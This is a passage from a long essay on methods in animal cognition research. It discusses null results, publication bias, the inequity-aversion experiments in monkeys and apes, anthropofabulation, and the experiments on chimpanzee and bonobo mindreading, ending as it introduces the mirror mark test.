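These figures don't show that most of the researchers misunderstood their results. The "no effect" category included statements such as "We found no evidence of an effect", which can be accurate after a weak study. Neyman himself used "accept" as shorthand for failing to reject the null hypothesis. Researchers were also more careful with claims about what their results meant beyond the study, hedging 45 of 63. Many of the articles had nothing to do with human-like abilities, including one which reported that body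 size did not influence the home ranges of seahorses.

Still, a reader who sees only the title or abstract may take failure on a weak test as proof that an animal lacks an ability. Schweinfurth and Frommen (2025), in *Beyond the null*, list many ways an animal can fail a test despite having the ability. Besides frightening, boring or confusing the animal, experimenters may leave out something it needs to perceive. Many fish, for example, communicate with ultraviolet colours, but people can't see these and tend to design experiments without ultraviolet light.

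Testing more animals doesn't solve these problems. If all 23 monkeys in the larger study are afraid of the apparatus, their pass rate will be lower than 75%, and the calculated power of 80% will be wrong. Schweinfurth and Frommen therefore recommend a positive control, which checks that the procedure can produce a response when it should. In one study, magpies showed no attraction to shiny objects but readily took food placed beside the objects. The birds were willing to approach, so their lack of interest in the objects was informative.

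Researchers can also use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. In the monkey example, if the procedure worked, three or fewer passes would be evidence that the monkeys lack an ability strong enough to produce a pass rate of 75% or more, whereas five passes would leave the question open.

### The preference for positive results

Treating failed tests as proof that an ability is absent makes animals look less capable, but the preference for publishing positive results often makes them look more capable. Schweinfurth and Frommen report that published research in many disciplines contains more positive findings than we should expect. The unpublished negative results in Farrar and colleagues' 2021 survey fit the same pattern.

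Suppose six research groups each run the eight-monkey test with different monkeys, and one succeeds while five fail. The success is about ten times as likely if the monkeys have the ability as if they don't, but the five failures together are about eight times as likely if they don't. All six results together are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the monkeys have the ability. If journals publish only the success, readers will see strong evidence for the ability when the full evidence is almost evenly balanced.

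In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues (2025) estimated how serious these problems are in research on learning, memory and decision-making. They used 28 papers containing meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. The original studies had an average power of about 17%, or 9% after correcting the estimated effects for publication bias. They cite corrected figures of 15% for ecology and evolution and 36% for psychology.

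At 9% power and a 5% risk of a false positive, a failed test is almost equally likely whether or not the effect exists. A significant result is less than twice as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't, so it isn't much better as evidence. Significant estimates from small studies also tend to be too large, because an estimate usually has to be unusually large to reach significance. Mizuno and colleagues calculated that, after correction, significant results in the original studies overstated the true effect nearly eightfold on average. They treated each meta-analysis's average effect as the true effect in every study it included, so a study of an especially capable species may have had more power than they estimated.

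This is a good reason to be sceptical of a surprising result from a few animals, but not to conclude that the animals lack the ability. In the meta-analyses, 18 of the 31 significant average effects were no longer significant after the correction. Reporting that these 18 effects don't exist would repeat the mistake that Farrar and colleagues found in titles and abstracts. Publication bias also doesn't always favour similarity to humans, since a report that apes lack something every child has can be striking too.

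We also can't rely on the two pressures to cancel out. The preference for positive results affects which studies people can read, while the default assumption of difference affects what they conclude when a study doesn't find an ability. People may be too confident in an ability because of one lucky published success, and too doubtful of another that researchers have tested only with badly designed tasks.

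Schweinfurth and Frommen want peer-reviewed journals to publish negative findings only if there is evidence that they are probably true. They worry that unreliable ones would clutter the literature, and suggest specialised journals or online platforms for the rest. None of the five failed monkey studies would meet this standard on its own, but together they nearly cancel out the one success. Anyone reviewing the evidence on those monkeys therefore needs to search the online platforms as well as the main journals.

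## Whether people over-attribute or under-attribute human traits

Journals that prefer positive results can make animals look too capable even if every researcher is impartial. Those who defend assuming that animals differ from humans doubt that researchers are impartial, and want this assumption to offset their bias. It can do so only if people mostly err in one direction and the assumption counteracts the specific mistake they are making.

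Mistakes about animal minds are hard to count because nobody has the correct answers to check against. The closest substitute is a famous human-like interpretation that other researchers have spent years trying to refute. They have been testing one such interpretation, that monkeys have a sense of fairness, for two decades.

### Cucumbers and grapes

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal described an experiment with brown capuchin monkeys that had learned to exchange a small rock for food. Two monkeys sat in adjoining cages and took turns. When both got cucumber, they completed 95% of the exchanges, according to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn’t Fair, and It’s Not Just Sour Grapes*. The rate fell to 60% when the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, and to 20% when the partner got the grape without doing anything for it. Some monkeys kept the rock, and some threw the cucumber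 away. Brosnan and de Waal took this as a sign of inequity aversion, a negative response to getting less than someone else, and suggested that the human sense of fairness has early evolutionary roots.

The result came from five females. Males had shown no such effect in preliminary tests. The females also refused more often when the grape went into an empty cage, so Wynne thought the sight of better food could explain the refusals. Brosnan and de Waal pointed out that refusals became rarer towards the end of a session with the empty cage, but more common with a partner who got free grapes. In each case all five monkeys changed in the same direction, but five monkeys will do that by chance once in 16 times, or about 6%, so this comparison could never have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The trend was weaker still when the partner worked for the grape.

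Other explanations soon followed, and Fletcher (2008) discussed two of them, frustration and food expectation. A monkey that had earned grapes earlier, when it was the partner, might be frustrated to get cucumber now. Or it might see its partner get a grape and expect one too. Under either explanation, the monkey isn't objecting to being worse off than its partner.

Experiments designed to exclude these explanations gave mixed results. Megan van Wolkenten repeated the study with 13 capuchins, adding controls for greed and frustration, and National Geographic's *Envious capuchin monkeys react badly to raw deals* reported that the monkeys still reacted to unequal treatment. In *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion*, McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues (2015) used a task in which monkeys had to give something up to reject an unequal division, and found no such reaction.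 Schweinfurth and Call (2021) reviewed the research on capuchins in *Inequity aversion in capuchins* and found that the results varied with the demands of the task and with how the monkeys were fed outside the experiment.

Jan Engelmann and his colleagues then proposed that the animals might be disappointed in the person, who could have given them the better food and didn't. In their test of nine chimpanzees, either a person or a machine always gave the chimpanzee the worse food. The better food went either to a partner or to an empty room.

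| Explanation | When the chimpanzee should refuse most |
|---|---|
| It expects the better food | No difference between the four conditions |
| It is disappointed in the person | When a person hands out the food, with or without a partner |
| It objects to inequity | When a partner gets the better food, from a person or a machine |

The chimpanzees refused food more often when a person handed it out, whether or not they had a partner. This counts against inequity aversion as the explanation, but it hardly makes the chimpanzees less like us. An animal that expects a particular person to treat it well, and reacts when he doesn't, may have a fairly sophisticated social life. If Brosnan and de Waal were wrong, they may have chosen the wrong human trait rather than credited the animals with too much.

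### What the pooled data show

For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues asked researchers for the original data from 30 publications and obtained them for 23. The data covered 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations, all from tasks in which an animal either accepted or refused what it was offered. The table converts their main estimates into odds ratios, where 1 means that refusals were equally likely on both sides of the comparison.

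| Comparison | Odds ratio for refusal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A partner gets a better deal, against all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food is on show, against no better food | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Better food is on show and a partner gets a better deal, against better food merely on show | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The last comparison is the most important, because the animal sees better food in both conditions. Giving that food to a partner made no difference on average. Engelmann co-wrote the paper, so a sceptic might suspect that the team favoured his explanation. The team registered the first comparison before collecting the data, which limits the room for bias, but the second and third were exploratory.

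The title of the article is accurate, but Ritov and colleagues go further in parts of the discussion. For example, they ask whether animals have any part of the human sense of fairness and write that the results "suggest that they do not." But the interval for the last comparison includes a 41% increase in the odds of refusal. For capuchins alone, with three studies and 30 monkeys, the estimated odds ratio is 1.39 and the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.29, so the effect could still double the odds. Elsewhere in the discussion, Ritov and colleagues accept that some species may show inequity aversion in other tasks or more natural settings.

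Pooling many species could also hide an effect in a few of them. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only species in which someone had reported inequity aversion, and again found no effect. They left out studies of dogs, which often report inequity aversion, because those experiments usually count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up. The seven publications whose data they couldn't get are a smaller worry, since only one had reported a positive result.

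### Bonobos, and unfairness now and then

Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. In the first, both kinds of food were always visible. After the team added older data from the same procedure, the odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were 3.25 times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better. But the experimenter picked up the better food only in the unequal condition, which might have raised the bonobo's expectations.

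The second experiment used Engelmann's design. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave better food to a partner, as we would expect if they objected to inequity. But they should then also have objected when a person did the same, as they had in the first experiment, and they didn't. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. Each bonobo met only the person or only the machine, so the striking result depends on three animals. The bonobos could also use a second device to get food without taking part in the unequal exchange, and they used it about equally often in all conditions. The researchers cautiously count the experiments as evidence of inequity aversion, though the first gives some support and the second gives little.

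Brosnan and her colleagues have since tested whether primates mind occasional unfairness. Petrova (2026) described the study in *Обезьяны проигнорировали единичные случаи несправедливости*, an article for the Russian science magazine N + 1. Chimpanzees, capuchins, squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys exchanged tokens while a partner got better food in a quarter or half of the trials. None of the four species showed inequity aversion, and the animals refused food more often when they were alone. Yet the same chimpanzees and capuchins had reacted to unequal treatment in earlier work by Brosnan's teams.

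The researchers suggest that primates may tolerate unfairness if it is rare enough, or that refusing food is a poor measure of what they notice. The second suggestion is reasonable, because a monkey that refuses cucumber gets nothing. In the first bonobo experiment, the bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials. Petrova adds that chimpanzees punish others who steal food obtained through joint work. But if refusals are evidence of inequity aversion, their absence is at least weak evidence against it.

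The 2003 conclusion was therefore premature, although it may still prove true of some species. Assuming by default that animals differ from humans would have prevented it, and so would the ordinary requirement to compare the unequal condition with the empty-cage condition first.

### Giving people the same test

Researchers often compare the monkeys' refusals with human behaviour in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that a person who rejects a bad offer reduces the inequality, while a monkey that throws away its cucumber increases it, because its partner keeps the grape. Refusal could therefore mean different things in the two cases.

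People, too, sometimes react to unequal offers without a partner. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment in which adults rejected unequal offers from a human more often than similar offers from a computer, but still rejected many of the computer's offers, even though nobody would have received the larger share. If monkeys did this, a critic might call it mere frustration. That explanation would have some merit, but it would also apply to part of the human behaviour.

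The best control is to give people the same task as the animals. Ritov and colleagues cite two studies that used equivalent procedures with humans and found that comparison with a partner had an effect beyond that of disappointment. These studies are a positive control for the animal results. If people had also ignored their partners, researchers would have had to suspect a problem with the task before drawing conclusions about monkeys.

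### An inflated picture of human thinking

People can also underrate animals by overrating humans. Buckner calls this anthropofabulation in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. The word combines anthropocentrism with confabulation, which means making up accounts of oneself and believing them. People who make this error define a vague term, such as "mindreading", so that only human-level performance counts, and they exaggerate how well humans usually perform.

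Mindreading is Buckner's main example. Sceptics such as Povinelli reserve the term for an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings, and that adults often handle social situations in "more chimp-like ways than young children". By that standard, most human social life doesn't involve mindreading. The sceptics may have identified a real human ability, but an animal that lacks it could still understand others much as people usually do.

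Definitions of this kind must also specify how reliably an animal has to detect another's state. Requiring perfect reliability would be too strict, since people often misjudge each other. Frequent false alarms may even be sensible. Suppose that an attack by an angry dominant male is 50 times as bad for a young male as running away. The young male should run whenever the chance that the other is angry exceeds 2%, so he will run from many males that aren't angry. An observer who scores only his accuracy will think he is bad at recognising anger, even though he may be estimating the chances well and responding sensibly.

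Buckner finds the same pattern in research on memory and metacognition. Some psychologists hold that an animal has episodic memory only if it consciously relives past events. But people largely reconstruct their memories, and patients who confabulate report the feeling of remembering events that never happened. Researchers often ask people whether they "remember" an event or merely "know" that it took place, and the answers don't become stable until late adolescence. Carruthers doubts that animals have metacognition because simpler processes could explain their performance, but he concedes that such processes could also explain most of the human evidence.

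The debate about fairness may contain a new example. Ritov and colleagues suggest that fairness may be too demanding for some animals, because to protest, an animal would have to track how the experimenter treats both partners, compare the treatment using a principle such as equality, realise that the experimenter could have acted differently and infer that it has been wronged. They also mention a child who protests because a sibling got a fancier present, but it is far from obvious that the child goes through all these steps. Their explanation of their statistical results depends on this account, though the results themselves do not.

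As a remedy, Buckner adapts David Hume's 1739 rule that any explanation of a mental operation common to humans and animals should apply to both. In Buckner's version, researchers should choose standards that ordinary people, including children, would meet, and be as sceptical about human evidence as about animal evidence. They can still study exceptional human abilities, provided they don't treat these as the only genuine form of a capacity.

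This rule is hard to apply because the standard depends on the age of the humans used for comparison. Six-month-old babies would set almost no standard, and no animal could meet one set by twenty-year-olds. Buckner suggests using children who have not yet had much experience that animals couldn't be given. This helps only if researchers agree on which experiences matter.

Some of the sceptics' evidence already meets his requirement. Young children can complete analogies and solve the trap tube, so a chimpanzee that fails these tasks is being compared with real human performance rather than an imagined standard. That comparison doesn't show whether the chimpanzee had a fair chance to pass.

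Similarly, Scotto (2024), in *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, writes that when researchers find a supposedly unique human trait in another species, some people look for a new candidate instead of asking how widely the old one occurs. This search can be reasonable, since humans may well have unique abilities. But someone who is sure beforehand that such a trait exists will learn little from each failure to find it.

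### Unequal tests for apes and children

Children usually have advantages over the apes psychologists compare them with. Buckner summarises a 2007 review in which the primatologist Christophe Boesch found unfair comparisons in nearly every experiment on mindreading. The chimpanzees were captive, while the children lived ordinary lives. Humans tested both groups, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children often had a parent nearby, but the chimpanzees were tested without their mothers. The materials were often familiar to the children and unfamiliar to the apes.

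These differences mean that species is only one possible explanation for the gap between the apes and the children. A captive ape might do worse than a child raised in a family because of its genes, its upbringing, an unfamiliar experimenter or a plastic box it has never seen before. The apes might still have done worse than the children in a fair test.

Reducing the differences sometimes changes the result. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported that chimpanzees failed a range of tasks about what other individuals can see. In 2008 Bulloch, Boysen and Furlong reported that other chimpanzees passed some of the same tasks, and suggested that more experience of working with people had helped them. They could not confirm this, because nobody had randomly assigned the chimpanzees to different upbringings. The extra experience might have taught them about seeing, or about which human postures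 tend to precede food.

The best example of a correction comes from rats. Zentall describes Harry Harlow's experiments on learning sets, in which monkeys improved with practice on problems that required choosing between two objects. Rats given similar problems hardly improved. But rats are mainly nocturnal and see much less sharply than monkeys. When Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz used odours instead of objects, the rats improved about as much as the monkeys had. The earlier failure was due more to rats' eyesight than to their capacity to learn.

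To discover this, the experimenters only had to ask which sense a rat would use. They did not have to assume that rats think like monkeys. Researchers who assumed difference would have drawn a conclusion from the first failure, while those who assumed similarity would have rejected that conclusion without finding out what had gone wrong.

### Which way the error runs

We can't tell from a count of famous mistakes whether people overrate or underrate animals on balance. When researchers claim that monkeys have a sense of fairness, critics look for controls that might overturn the claim. Fewer critics challenge a report that rats are slow learners, and finding the mistake requires redesigning the whole test. Overestimates are therefore probably easier to expose, so even if most known errors were overestimates, the undiscovered ones might not be.

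The known cases suggest that whether people over-attribute or under-attribute human traits depends on the trait, the species and the observer. With the horse Clever Hans, people overrated his arithmetic and underrated his eyesight at the same time. Researchers who saw fairness in capuchins may have overrated the monkeys' interest in their partners. Researchers who tested rats on visual tasks underrated the rats' ability to learn. Someone who demands the most abstract kind of mindreading may underrate a chimpanzee, even if they correctly explain how it solved a particular task.

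Buckner points out that anthropomorphism affects how people interpret results, while anthropofabulation affects what they decide to test for. Following the Canon can keep someone from reading too much into a monkey's refusal, but neither the Canon nor a similarity default can lower an inflated standard. A researcher who presumes that chimpanzees share human memory, and then tests them for perfect recall, will soon abandon the presumption because the chimpanzees failed a test that humans would fail too.

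It makes more sense to choose a remedy that fits the kind of mistake. Where a result depends on judgement, such as whether one ape is comforting another, someone who doesn't know the experimental condition can score the video. This blind scoring counters bias in both hopeful and dismissive observers, so nobody needs to know beforehand which way the bias runs. In the bonobo study, a second person scored 15% of the videos and agreed completely with the first. Their agreement shows that the definitions were clear, but not that either scorer was unaware of what the partner had received, because two people with the same expectation can make the same mistake.

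Blind scoring would have mattered less there than in a study of comforting, because a refusal usually just meant that a bonobo hadn't returned the token within 60 seconds. The experimenter had more influence than the scorer. In some trials the experimenter waited for a bonobo to come back before offering the token, and the team discarded 60 trials for departures like this from the original procedure. Using a machine to hand out the food removes much of this discretion, along with any unconscious signals like those Hans used.

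Researchers have to decide how much understanding counts as "mindreading" or "fairness" before they test the animals, because they can't use any of these methods to work it out. They can check their standard by giving ordinary children and adults the same task, with as little instruction as possible. If many of these people fail, the standard is too high or the task is bad.

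## How the default decided what counted as evidence: chimpanzee mindreading and the mirror test

Researchers have argued about mindreading in chimpanzees since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in the title of an article whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The two sides have mostly agreed about what the chimpanzees did, but they have disagreed about which results mattered and which needed explaining away, largely because they started from different assumptions.

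Premack and Woodruff tested one chimpanzee, the same Sarah who later completed analogies. They showed her videotapes of a person with a problem, such as being locked in a cage or shivering beside a broken heater. They then gave her several photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a key or a burning wick. She consistently chose the solution, and Premack and Woodruff concluded that she understood what the person was trying to do.

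Someone who assumed difference could answer that Sarah had lived among household objects for years, so she might have matched things she had often seen together, such as keys and locks, without thinking about what the man wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded that a test of mindreading has to be new to the animal, because otherwise past rewards may explain its success. Tauzin (2025) still applies this lesson to new experiments in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*.

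Povinelli and two colleagues ran into this problem in 1990. Their chimpanzees could ask either of two people for hidden food, and came to prefer the person who had seen it hidden. But *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) points out that the animals needed scores of trials to develop this preference and found out after each one whether they had chosen correctly. They could have learned whom to pick without understanding why. Povinelli failed to get the same result with other chimpanzees in 1994.

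In 1996 he and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people. The chimpanzees did well when one person faced them and the other had her back turned, but they chose at random when only one had a bucket over her head. A sceptic could explain the success by a simple rule, such as begging from whoever faces you, and treat the failure as the informative result.

Researchers who expected similarity instead looked for flaws in the experiments, because they had reports of chimpanzees covering a fear grin with a hand, or ignoring fruit in a tree until their companions had left. Hare and colleagues suggested that the tasks were unnatural because in each one a person helped a chimpanzee get food that a single animal could keep, whereas chimpanzees almost always compete for such food. According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), nearly all the laboratory failures had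 involved cooperation with people, while many of the promising observations from the wild involved competition.

This was a testable explanation rather than a mere excuse, because it implied that chimpanzees should do better when they compete with each other.

### Competing for food

The first test appeared in 2000. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (conspecifics are members of the same species), Hare, Call and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a middle room. Both could look under their doors while a person placed two pieces of food in the room. Sometimes one piece lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Dominants took almost everything they could see and reach. Subordinates strongly preferred the hidden piece to one that both animals could see. The subordinates got a small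 head start, and on some trials the dominant's door was shut, so they couldn't simply react to what the dominant was doing.

Sceptics who repeated the experiment agreed that subordinates ended up with more of the hidden food. That can happen just because the dominant eats the rest, so the sceptics gave more weight to which piece the subordinate approached first. They found no reliable preference for the hidden piece. The subordinates that tended to approach it first did so even when the barrier did not block the dominant's view.

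In 2001, Hare and colleagues moved from testing whether chimpanzees know what a rival can see to testing whether they know what it has seen. They formed 33 pairs from 12 chimpanzees, nine of which served as subordinates, and gave each pair 16 trials. A piece of fruit always lay behind one of two cloth bags, out of the dominant's sight, so the conditions differed only in what had happened earlier. In some trials, the dominant had watched a person hide the fruit. In others, its door had been shut while the person did so. In the rest, it had seen the fruit hidden but not seen the person move it to the other bag afterwards.

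Subordinates got more fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed. This measure has a flaw too, because a dominant that knows where the fruit is can go straight to it, and the bags were one metre from the dominant's door and two from the subordinate's. A better measure is how often the subordinate decided not to approach, since it had to decide before the dominant came in. Eight subordinates held back at different rates in the basic conditions, all of them more often when the dominant had watched. When the dominant had missed the move, six of seven animals differed in the same direction, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

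In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the dominant chimpanzee that had watched the food being hidden with one that hadn't, and subordinates adjusted to the change. In a third, they hid two pieces of food, only one of which the dominant had seen hidden. Subordinates didn't consistently choose the safer piece. Hare and colleagues put this failure down to "the changed nature of the competition" and not to a lack of understanding. They may be right, but the animals were already competing with other chimpanzees for food, as the researchers had recommended, so they needed a different explanation from the one they had used for the begging tests.

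### The logical problem

Sceptics also had an objection that no improvement of this kind could meet. It is now known as the logical problem.

A chimpanzee can't observe a mental state, so if it works out what a rival sees, it has to start from something it can observe, such as the direction of the rival's eyes and whether anything blocks the view. A mindreader infers from a clear line of sight that the rival sees the food, and then predicts that the rival will go for it. A behaviour-reader makes the same prediction directly from the line of sight. Experimenters can change only the observable cues, and both kinds of animal will notice the change and expect the same thing. So an animal that tracks only behaviour could pass every test of this kind.

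The conclusion then depends on the default. Derek Penn and Povinelli required researchers to rule out behaviour-reading first, so for them none of the successes counted as evidence of mindreading. Someone without that requirement could say that the experiments ruled out neither explanation.

Tomasello and Call's argument from unification is that one hypothesis, mindreading, replaces many rules. Its strength depends on how many rules are needed and how likely chimpanzees without mindreading are to have them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five experiments need five different rules, and that chimpanzees without mindreading have an independent 80% chance of possessing each one. They would then pass all five tests with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If mindreaders are sure to pass, the five successes triple the odds in favour of mindreading. Two researchers who agree on this can still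 reach different conclusions, because one who began at even odds should end at about 75%, and one who began at 10% should end at about 25%.

The argument is much weaker if one rule explains all five results, as Lurz's rule that dominants go for food in their line of gaze could. With a single rule, the behaviour-reader passes all five tests 80% of the time, so the successes hardly favour mindreading. But Lurz's rule would have to be extended to explain the 2001 experiments, because a subordinate would need to remember where the dominant had a line of gaze earlier, and which of two dominants had it.

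Critics also complain that sceptics invent their rules after seeing the results. Tomasello and Call (2006) wrote in *Do chimpanzees know what others see* that such explanations have an "ad hoc feeling", especially since there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experiences they would need to learn the rule. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that the sceptics' account is "only capable of 'predicting' new findings after they are discovered".

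Halina compares this to a man who fires at a board and then paints a target around the holes. She also proposes that experimenters should have to exclude a rival explanation only if it has some evidence of its own. An inborn rule invented to fit one result doesn't meet this standard, but one early criticism of the 2000 experiment did. According to that criticism, a dominant heading for the visible food may simply have frightened the subordinate away from it, as anyone who knew how chimpanzees treat dominants might expect.

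Her standard is good, but Lurz's proposal meets it. Other experiments have shown that chimpanzees follow the gaze of people and other chimpanzees and can use it to find food. Line of gaze is therefore a serious rival explanation rather than one invented to fit the results. Settling the dispute required an experiment in which chimpanzees that track only line of gaze would behave differently from chimpanzees that understand seeing.

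### False beliefs

In 2008 Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees have a theory of mind but probably don't understand false beliefs. Understanding false beliefs is more demanding than understanding what others see and know, because the animal has to expect someone to act on a belief that the animal itself knows is wrong. Apes had repeatedly failed tests in which they had to show this understanding by choosing food.

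People who assumed difference could have stopped there. But children also fail the traditional tests until about age four, although researchers had reported that infants pass a version that records only where they look. In 2016 Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, including Call and Tomasello, adapted the infant version for apes in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*.

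The apes watched short films in which a man quarrels with an ape-like character called King Kong. In the first film, Kong hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. In one version, the man leaves, and Kong moves to the other haystack before running off. When the man comes back, he walks towards a point midway between the haystacks. An eye tracker recorded which haystack the ape looked at first. In the second film, Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes.

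Of 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans that saw the first film, 30 looked at a haystack, and 20 of them looked first at the one where the man had last seen Kong. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. With the second film, 17 of the 22 apes that looked at a box looked first at the one where the man wrongly believed the stone to be, a statistically significant result. The combined result for the 29 apes that saw both films was stronger still.

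The films showed many events that were new to the apes and ended before the man searched, so the apes couldn't learn from the outcome. Heyes suggested that general effects of memory and attention might explain where the apes looked, even if they weren't thinking about minds. The team then ran a control that replaced the man with an inanimate object, and concluded that such effects weren't enough to explain the looks (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017, *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*).

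The logical problem remained, because the apes could have used the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues conceded this, but argued that the rule doesn't easily fit the rest of the evidence, which is the argument from unification again.

### Looking through a barrier

In 1998 Heyes had proposed a way round the logical problem, now called the goggles test. The experimenter lets an animal wear two kinds of goggles that look the same from outside, one transparent and one opaque, then tests whether it expects someone else wearing each kind to be able to see. The animal has never watched anyone behave in either pair, so it can't have learned a rule from their behaviour and can only use its own experience of wearing them.

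Chimpanzees did poorly on the first versions. They didn't beg more from a person in a see-through visor than from one in an opaque visor. Karg and three colleagues (2015) found that they didn't follow the gaze of a person in a see-through mask more often either. But in the same study, chimpanzees competing for food preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew was opaque rather than one that looked identical but was transparent. Sceptics cited the begging results, while defenders cited the stealing results and said that apes try harder when they compete.

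*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) combined Heyes's idea with the Kong films. The researchers showed 23 apes an opaque cloth barrier and another 24 a barrier that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the man hides behind the barrier while Kong takes the object out of its box and carries it off. If the apes apply their own experience to the man, only those that had been shown the opaque barrier should expect him to look for the object in the box.

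The apes' first looks didn't differ between the groups. But over the six seconds in which the man reached towards the boxes, apes in the opaque group looked longer at the old box, while apes in the other group showed no preference. The difference was significant (p = 0.033). This result is weaker than it sounds, because only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, and the researchers had two measures, which gave them two chances of a significant result. A common correction for two measures would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the result would no longer be significant. But earlier research with people had found the six-second measure more consistent, and the apes in the 2016 study had shown the same pattern on it.

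Kano and colleagues also dealt with objections that Heyes had raised to a similar test on infants. They used unfamiliar cloth, had the same person demonstrate both barriers in the same way, and checked that both groups of apes had watched equally closely as Kong removed the object.

They then set out how the sceptics would have to change their rule. The old rule was that people search for things where they last saw them, and the new one is that they search in the last place to which they had a line of sight "unobstructed by a learned property of a barrier". An ape could follow this rule without any idea of what it is like to see. But it would have to learn from its own view that the cloth lets light through, and apply this to a man it has never seen behind such cloth. That is already a good part of what most people mean by understanding that somebody can see.

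### Bonobos and ignorance

Alia Martin and Laurie Santos argued in 2016 that the earlier experiments showed at most that primates recognise what others know. A chimpanzee might avoid food that it knows a rival has seen, but have no thoughts about the mind of a rival that hasn't seen it.

In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) therefore tested whether bonobos would inform a partner who didn't know where food was hidden. A bonobo watched food go under one of three cups. Its human partner either watched through a window in a barrier or sat behind a barrier he couldn't see through. He then waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was, before he reached for a cup. The odds that a bonobo would point to the right cup were about 3.4 times as high when its partner hadn't seen where the food went, and it pointed sooner.

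The study tested three bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, giving each animal 24 trials of each kind. Krupenye wasn't necessarily surprised, since years of working with apes had made him strongly suspect that they understand ignorance (Michigan Public, 2025). Catherine Crockford, who has studied how wild chimpanzees warn each other about snakes, called the study valuable but credited the effect to "at least two of three bonobos".

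Tauzin instead suspected that the bonobos pointed because of how they had been rewarded. During training they had learned that a partner who saw the food being hidden would give it to them whether they pointed or not. When he hadn't seen it, they got the food only a third of the time if they stayed still. So they may have learned when pointing helps them get food. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, which counts somewhat against this, but three animals provide little power to detect it. And a bonobo that has lived with people for decades may have learned much earlier that pointing usually works.

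Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raise a subtler possibility, that the bonobos may have pointed without attributing ignorance to anyone. A prisoner chained up in a dungeon, with the key outside the window, would bang on the window and point when a stranger walked past, despite having no idea what the stranger knew. They propose tests in which this explanation and real understanding of ignorance make different predictions. The last column of the table adds Tauzin's explanation.

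| Situation | Bonobo understands that its partner doesn't know | Bonobo has no idea what its partner knows | Bonobo has learned when pointing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner saw the hiding | Seldom points | Seldom points, because here it can tell that he knows | Seldom points |
| Partner didn't see it | Often points | Often points | Often points |
| Partner who didn't see it finds the food at once among 50 hiding places | Surprised | Not surprised | Not surprised |
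| Partner who didn't see it starts looking for clues | Expected this | Expected nothing in particular | Expected nothing in particular |

In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) said that their reading fits the wider literature better, but agreed that the experiment couldn't rule out the other reading and endorsed the proposed tests. None of the three parties appealed to a default to settle the matter.

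Researchers still differ over which failures count. Tauzin and his colleagues had tested more apes on a task that was new to them, and the apes didn't adapt their pointing to what a person knew, although human infants did. He concluded that such communication may be unique to humans. Townrow and Krupenye replied that apes need to be proficient at pointing and to know that their partner will help. They may be right, but their reply is hard to reconcile with Hare and colleagues' 2001 explanation, which blamed the early failures on tasks in which a cooperative human helps an ape get food. The bonobos succeeded in exactly such a task. Perhaps bonobos differ from chimpanzees, or perhaps long contact with people explains the bonobos' success. Either way, calling a task unnatural can't explain a failure unless someone specifies beforehand which tasks are natural for which animals.

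Training can also hide failures. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* (2025) reports tests of Kanzi alone. The researchers had begun to train four other bonobos but gave up because the animals made too little progress in pointing at people. This doesn't show that those four lacked the ability under study, but it does mean that Kanzi's results show only what one unusual bonobo can do, not how common the ability is.

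### A fish in front of a mirror

Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test in 1970 to find out whether animals recognise themselves. The experimenter lets the animal get used to a mirror, then anaesthetises it and dabs dye that it can't smell or feel on a part of its face that it can't see directly, such as the brow. After the animal wakes, the experimenter counts how often it touches the mark, first without the mirror and then with it. An animal that touches the mark more often when it can see its reflection presumably recognises the face as its own. Gallup's chimpanzees passed and his monkeys didn't, which many people took as a sign that self-awareness is limited to a few species.

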